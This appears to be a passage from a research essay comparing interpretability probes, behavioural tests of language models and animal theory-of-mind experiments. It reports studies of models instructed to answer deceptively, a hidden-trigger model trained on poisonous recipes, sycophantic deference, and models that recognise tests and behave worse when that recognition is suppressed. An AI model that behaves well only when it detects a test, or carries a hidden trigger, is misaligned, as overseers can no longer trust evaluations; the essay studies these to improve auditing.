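Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021. The method removes the information that a probe uses and tests whether the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correspond to how much the model relies on that information.

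Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this idea to individual features. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then ranked the features from a sparse autoencoder by how strongly a truth probe weighted them, and separately by how much a small change in each would affect the answer. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

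The researchers deleted the same number of features from each of three groups and counted how many answers changed. In the second test below, they ranked the features using half the statements and measured the effect on the other half.

| Features deleted | Average of five repetitions | Separate statements |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 5.9% | 8.5% |
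| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the largest comparison the researchers highlight, deleting 54 features that were high in both rankings changed 27 per cent of answers. The gap between the first two groups is fairly small in the table, especially on separate statements. The first group also had an advantage, because they chose it partly for its likely effect on the answer. The experiment is still good evidence that a large probe weight is a poor guide to what a model uses.

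Deleting the shared features did not make the model more honest. On 800 statements, the deletion changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". It may have changed the model's bias towards answering "True" without changing how well the model distinguished true statements from false ones. The researchers could use signal detection theory to separate these two effects if they counted "True" answers separately for true and false statements.

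Zhong and colleagues found the same difference between their tools. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only about 2 per cent of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended much more on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it. This probably explains why relevance patching improved the auditor's predictions and the logit lens did not.

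### Features a model uses but a probe misses

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model ignores a property. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user. One of its layers might represent whether the user believes a claim and whether the answer accepts it, as two separate numbers. There are four combinations, and agreement occurs in two of them:

| | Answer accepts the claim | Answer rejects the claim |
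|---|---|---|
| **User believes it** | Agreement | Disagreement |
| **User doubts it** | Disagreement | Agreement |

No weighted sum of the two numbers can separate the two matching combinations from the two mismatched ones, so a linear probe for agreement would fail at this layer. A later layer can still combine the numbers and raise the score when they match. The four-cell sycophancy test would detect this preference for agreement however the network computed it.

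A probe can also fail because features overlap in the activations, or because it reads the wrong layer. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders for its Claude models each read a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, so they may miss information in other layers.

A probe can also learn a shortcut from its training examples, as the classifier trained to detect lies did with emotional tone. Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Sahoo and colleagues in which highly accurate probes relied on the format of the task. In the 2026 contests between 37 features of text, a feature's strength for a probe was only weakly correlated with its strength for a fine-tuned model, so a probe's reliance on a shortcut is weak evidence that the model relies on it too. Developers need to test probes with conflicting cues, as they would the model.

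### Combining the two kinds of evidence

A developer can use internal methods to suggest cues and behavioural tests to find out whether they matter. One procedure has three steps:

1. Look for a candidate cue with an attribution map, a sparse autoencoder or random masking.
2. Change that cue in the input while holding the others fixed, and measure how much the model's choices change.
3. Delete the matching feature from the activations and repeat the second step. If the model uses that feature to respond to the cue, the cue should now have less effect.

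Consider the invented assistant from the four-cell sycophancy test, whose answers depended on both the truth and the user's opinion. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that is active when the user sounds convinced. The developer deletes it and runs the test again, then does the same with a random feature of similar size. The table gives the average change in acceptance when each cue changes, again with invented figures:

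| | Effect of the user's opinion | Effect of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 35 points | 60 points |
| Suspected feature deleted | 10 points | 58 points |
| Random feature deleted | 34 points | 59 points |

Deleting the suspected feature reduced the effect of the user's opinion by 25 points, while the sham deletion reduced it by 1 point. The feature therefore seems to account for about 24 of the 35 points. The effect of whether the claim was true hardly changed, so the deletion did not simply damage the model's ability to judge claims.

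The developer should also add the feature when the user gives no opinion. If the feature is enough to produce the deference, adding it should raise acceptance of false claims from 8 per cent towards the 45 per cent seen when the user believes them.

If deleting the feature makes no difference, the developer may have chosen the wrong feature, or other features may carry the same information. The cue still controls the assistant's behaviour, as the second step showed. If deletion reduces the effects of both opinion and truth, it has probably disrupted something more general.

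#### Attempts so far

Lapuschkin's group carried out the first two steps by using heatmaps to find the copyright tag and then editing it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a similar sequence with a model that was biased against AI regulation. A sparse autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. The auditor identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with a behavioural tool that began many answers for the model, so the internal clue was helpful but not essential.

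Evidence from inside a model can also help researchers find faults in its training data. Šekrst and Geld recount that a natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led Anthropic's researchers to training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers.

Such descriptions can be unreliable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested, among other things, whether the descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model. Performance on every test improved early in the autoencoders' training, but further training sometimes made it worse. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that rebuilding an activation and explaining it are different tasks.

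Research on whether Claude recognises tests has used nearly the full procedure. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested. The researchers compared test conversations with ordinary ones, edited prompts to make them more realistic, and steered the model towards and away from this apparent awareness. Each change moved the autoencoder's measure of awareness in the expected direction.

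Šekrst and Geld object that the same results could come from a feature that responds to artificial prompts or to a benchmark's format. A conflict test could help separate these explanations. Researchers could put real users' requests into a benchmark format and rewrite benchmark questions as ordinary requests. If the measure followed the format in both cases, it would be a poor measure of whether the model believed it was being tested.

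The most useful trial of the whole procedure would start with a cue that researchers had planted and measured. Wang and colleagues have built suitable models, whose medical answers are biased by a patient's gender, age or race. The test cases come in matched sets that differ only in whether the relevant detail appears. An auditor who did not know the bias could look for it with interpretability tools and confirm it with the matched cases. Deleting the suspected feature should make the answers within each matched set more similar, without making the model worse at other medical questions.

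## What behaviour cannot settle

Different inner processes can produce the same behaviour in two animals or two models. This is the *many-to-one problem*. Each test design rules out some of these processes, but usually leaves others that would have given the same results.

The problem came up in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which compared people and language models in the inspection game. The player is an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent decides whether to inspect. The opponent adapts, so the player has to anticipate its next move. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did.

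Three other models earned more when a prompt made them predict the opponent's move before choosing. Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains to better prediction, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the opponent more accurately than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted less accurately than chance, yet its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped some models simply by making them harder to predict.

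Bayes' rule shows when a result can help to choose between two explanations, A and B:

P(A | result) / P(B | result) = [P(result | A) / P(result | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B predict the result equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, and the result doesn't change the odds. Repeating the test doesn't change them either. An experimenter can look for a new test on which A and B differ, or argue that one of them was more plausible to begin with. Psychologists have done both for more than 40 years in a dispute about apes.

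### Do apes know what others see?

In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing or believing, to others. Sceptics think apes may predict what others will do from observable behaviour alone, such as which way the others are facing.

In experiments by Povinelli and Eddy (1996), chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two trainers, only one of whom could see them. They preferred a trainer who faced them to one whose back was turned, but did not prefer a trainer with open eyes to one with closed eyes. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, argued that even perfect scores would not have shown whether chimpanzees understand seeing. A test like this can show which visible cues a chimpanzee uses, but not whether it uses them because they indicate seeing.

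A developer looking for a misaligned feature often needs to identify only the cue the model responds to. If an assistant's answers follow the user's opinion, the developer has found the problem, whether or not the assistant represents the user as having beliefs. The inner process matters when the developer wants to predict what the assistant will do in untested situations.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, extended the objection to experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food. The low-ranking animal was less likely to go for the food if the dominant had watched the experimenter hide it. It may have understood that the dominant knew where the food was, or it may have followed a rule that a dominant goes after food it was facing when the food was hidden. Replacing the dominant with another that had been absent did not distinguish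 between these explanations, because the rule covers that case too.

They argue that better controls cannot settle whether an ape infers what another can see, and warn that with experiments of this kind, "Control will chase control with no end in sight." The ape must base any such inference on something observable, and a rule that goes directly from that observation to the expected behaviour will make the same prediction.

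#### The goggles test

Povinelli and Vonk's solution adapts a suggestion by Heyes, now known as the *goggles test*. A chimpanzee first puts each of two buckets over its own head. The red one leaves it in darkness, but it can see through the blue one. It then meets two people, one wearing each bucket. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it cannot be using a rule learned from watching others wear the buckets, because it has never seen anyone do so.

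Penn and Povinelli reported a negative result from a version with visors. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, then tried two other versions at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned that they could see through one mask but not another that looked the same. The experimenter then held a mask to her face and turned towards a toy. The chimpanzees looked in the same direction on about 60 per cent of trials, whichever kind of mask they had experienced. In a similar experiment, 18-month-old infants had distinguished see-through blindfolds from opaque ones.

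In the second version, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from either of two boxes, one with an opaque lid and one with a mesh lid. Each chimpanzee had seen through the mesh when the lid was open, but the closed lid looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side. The experimenter could still see through it, and pulled the food away if she saw a chimpanzee reaching for it. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time.

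The chimpanzees chose the opaque box 13 or 14 times out of 24, when guessing would give 12. Only the opaque box brought food, so they could have learned to prefer it during the test. Karg and colleagues found no improvement over time, but gradual learning would be hard to detect with such a small effect. The preference disappeared when the experimenter left the room, but that control used a transparent lid in place of the mesh, so the experiment did not check whether the chimpanzees would avoid the mesh when nobody was watching.

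Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Some experienced a cloth barrier as opaque and the others as see-through, although the two looked identical from a distance. All then watched a video in which a man saw someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes. The man went behind the barrier, and the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. The researchers calculated

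(time on first box − time on second box) / (time on both boxes).

An ape that thought the man had seen nothing from behind the barrier should have expected him to search the first box. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque did look longer at that box, and they scored higher than the see-through group (*p* = 0.033). But the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, and 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither.

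These designs separate some of the explanations:

| What the ape might be doing | Competing for hidden food | Goggles test |
|---|---|---|
| Using a rule learned from others' behaviour around that object | Passes | Fails |
| Working out whether something blocks the line between eyes and object | Passes | Passes |
| Attributing the experience of seeing | Passes | Passes |

If the positive results hold up, they make the first explanation unlikely for these apes. They don't distinguish between the other two, as Kano and colleagues acknowledge. An ape could learn that a barrier blocks the line between eyes and object, then apply what it already knows about how others behave around such barriers. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews argues that Povinelli and Vonk's proposal is open to the same criticism they made of earlier experiments. She suggests studying whether apes look for explanations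 when someone behaves strangely.

The dispute continues. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from a similar test. Townrow and Krupenye found that bonobos pointed to food more often when a person did not know where it was, and took this as evidence of mind-reading. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the bonobos had learned from earlier trials that they would get the food without pointing if the person had seen it hidden.

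A cautious vocabulary lets researchers describe such results without claiming to know the mechanism. In *Position*, Rane and colleagues give the example of meerkats. Adults give young pups injured prey, and do so less as the pups grow up. This looks like teaching, but most definitions require the teacher to represent what the pupil knows, so researchers call it "functional" teaching. A developer could similarly report functional deference to users if a model's answers shift towards the user's opinion, whatever the reason.

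### Morgan's canon

When the available tests cannot distinguish between two explanations, many psychologists use a rule that C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Under *Morgan's canon*, nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it adequately. Buckner notes in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that the lower processes usually include reflexes, instincts and simple associations.

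The best argument for the canon is that people see minds too readily. George Romanes described scorpions attempting suicide and foxes taking revenge in *Animal Intelligence* (1882), according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The canon counteracts this tendency. It also leads to better experiments, because someone who believes that a horse can calculate has little reason to check whether it is using a simpler method, such as responding to a signal from the questioner.

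Povinelli and Vonk add an argument specific to mind-reading. Both sides agree that chimpanzees sort behaviour into categories, such as threats. The claim that chimpanzees also attribute mental states adds a second process, which should explain something that sorting behaviour cannot.

Heyes does not think simplicity can settle the matter. Premack and Woodruff had suggested that an ape is not intelligent enough to be a behaviourist, implying that mind-reading might be simpler for the ape. Heyes rejects that argument too, because nobody has a measure of simplicity that would allow the comparison. Even with such a measure, researchers would need a reason to think the simpler process was more likely in this case.

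Other critics think the fear of overestimating animals has led researchers to deny abilities that animals have. When Jane Goodall reported in 1960 that chimpanzees used sticks to fish for termites, many scientists were sceptical, though Darwin and his contemporaries had accepted tool use in apes. Researchers who assume an ability is absent may also fail to design a fair test for it.

Buckner argues that people compound the error by comparing animals and machines with an idealised human. He estimates that an infant who learns about a toy in one session has had tens of thousands of training examples, so the contrast with an image classifier that needs millions of pictures is smaller than it seems. At ten images a second, ten minutes with the toy provides 6,000 views, and the brain may replay them during sleep. Experimenters have likewise compared children tested on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees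 facing a stranger through Plexiglas.

Morgan's canon can guide the choice of which explanation to test next, but it is a poor reason to accept one without a test. It is also hard to apply to networks because researchers haven't agreed which of their processes count as lower. Recalling a stored answer may seem simpler than calculating it, but storing millions of answers could take more of a network's capacity than learning the calculation. Wrongly dismissing a harmful feature is also worse than wrongly suspecting one, because the developer may release a harmful model rather than just run some unnecessary tests.

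### When a failed test is wrong

A *false negative* is a test result that misses something the subject has. For example, the dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward because they followed the container instead. According to Voudouris and colleagues, later experiments using several independent measures suggest that dogs do understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

Apes have also failed tests that did not suit them. Gibbons ignored tools on the ground, so researchers thought the animals could not use them. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up from a flat surface. They readily used the tools when experimenters hung the tools from a branch. For years, great apes failed tests of whether they understood false beliefs, until *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016) reported success with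 a test that only required them to watch a video. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports another success with a different method.

Language models have made arithmetic errors because of the way they receive numbers. Before a model processes a text, a program divides it into *tokens*, chunks that the model treats as single symbols. A common number such as 100 may be one token, while a longer number becomes several. Suppose the program groups digits in threes from the left, and the sum is 1234 + 567:

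| Grouping | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123, 4 | 567 |
| From the right | 1, 234 | 567 |

Grouping digits from the left makes the 123 in a four-digit number look like the counterpart of 567, although it stands for 1,230. Grouping from the right puts digits of the same place value together. Voudouris and colleagues report that models did much better when researchers reduced this problem. The earlier errors came at least partly from the format of the numbers, so they were weak evidence that the models could not add.

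Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before answering can have a similar effect. GPT-3, an early language model, often failed mathematical word problems but solved them when the prompt included "Let's think step by step."

A test can also miss a misaligned feature if the model relies on it only in other settings. An assistant might ignore a user's opinion on a multiple-choice quiz but defer to it in a long conversation about the user's own work. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent, unless the same test detects a deliberately planted version of the feature, like those auditors have investigated.

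### What is harder with models

A language model accepts almost any text, while a pigeon in a test chamber sees a screen and a few keys. If a prompt can vary in just 50 ways, each with two options, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 36 years. Testing every pair of features is much easier, because there are only 1,225 pairs with four combinations each, but testing pairs could miss a behaviour that requires five particular features at once.

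Rare triggers are a related problem. If a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears once in a million conversations, 100,000 tests would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would appear about 100 times a day. When *n* random tests find no failures, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests, that limit is 0.03 per cent. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, so the limit does not hold if someone knows the trigger and uses it on purpose.

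Searching near a suspected trigger is more efficient than testing at random, but the developer has to suspect the trigger first. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved after a question about a fishing trip. Someone who had not seen the training data would have had little reason to ask that question.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and some mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be being tested. In some experiments, models behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition. Passing a recognisable test therefore doesn't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

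Animals, like models, can behave differently when they are being watched. Karg's chimpanzees preferred the box that hid their hands when the experimenter was present, but not when she had left the room. Experimenters can film an animal from outside the room and be fairly sure that it does not know about the camera, but it is harder to be sure that a prompt contains nothing a model could recognise as part of a test.

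A developer can treat resemblance to a test as another cue and vary it separately from the opportunity to misbehave:

| | Looks like a test | Looks like ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance to misbehave** | Measure misbehaviour | Measure misbehaviour |
| **No such chance** | Control | Control |

If misbehaviour is more common in the upper right cell than in the upper left, the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. If the two rates are equal, either the model behaves the same way in both settings or the "ordinary" prompts were not convincing. Developers can make these prompts more convincing by starting from real conversations. They can also monitor the model in actual use, but misbehaviour there may cause real harm.

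### What is easier with models

Several problems in the ape experiments would not arise with networks. Kano's group had to divide the apes between the two barriers, because an ape that has seen through a barrier cannot forget it. The two sets of apes might therefore have differed for reasons other than their experience with the barriers. With a network, researchers can give each kind of experience to an exact copy of the same model.

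Individual differences are a problem even in simple conditioning. When a dog salivates at a tone that has come before food, the cause may not be the pairing, because Rane and colleagues point out that repeated feeding might make a dog salivate more readily at anything. A dog given only food would be a useful comparison, but the two dogs may naturally salivate by different amounts. Experimenters therefore prefer to train one dog with two tones, only one of which comes with food. Copies of a network have no such individual differences before training.

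Food on test trials could have taught Karg's chimpanzees which box to choose, and Castro's pigeons may have changed their strategy after early tests. A model with frozen weights avoids this problem. It can also be tested on far more trials than the chimpanzees, whose six-point preference came from 24 trials per animal.

An animal's history is usually uncertain. Karg and colleagues thought it unlikely that their chimpanzees had ever watched others look through screens, but they could not check every day of the animals' lives. A developer can search a model's training data for a phrase, or invent one that does not appear there. Povinelli and Vonk require an arbitrary cue that the subject has not met before, and this is therefore easier to arrange for a model than for an ape. Outside researchers seldom have this advantage, because companies rarely publish all their training data.

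Researchers can test where a behaviour came from by retraining the model. A developer who suspects that an assistant defers to users because users in the training data were usually right could train two copies from the same starting weights. The user's opinion would correlate with the correct answer in one copy's training data but not in the other's. If only the first copy learned to defer, and this happened again with other starting weights, the correlation would be the likely cause. The main limitation is cost, so researchers usually have to retrain small models or repeat only the last stages of training. A large model trained from the beginning may respond differently.

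### Are language models too different from animals?

Some researchers doubt that methods for testing animals can reveal much about language models. Language models learn mostly from huge amounts of human writing, not through a body and senses as animals do, and they lack even the distant ancestry that people share with bees and octopuses. They can also answer questions about themselves, so it may seem perverse to test them as if they could not speak.

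Rane and colleagues reply that animals differ enormously from one another, yet researchers have found experimental principles that work across them. They also think that tests which depend little on language can help separate fluent answers from real understanding. They concede that the methods may prove less informative than they expect. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell quotes the psychologist Michael Frank, who calls children another kind of alien intelligence and makes a similar case for methods used to study them.

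The objection is strongest against conclusions drawn from similar behaviour. GPT-4o and pigeons both do better when items are further apart in an order, but this is weak evidence that they use the same process. The objection is much weaker against the experimental designs, because changing one cue while holding the others fixed shows whether a response depends on that cue in that setting, for a horse, a pigeon or a language model. Subjects differ in how easily the experimenter can change the cue alone and in how many other settings remain to be tested.
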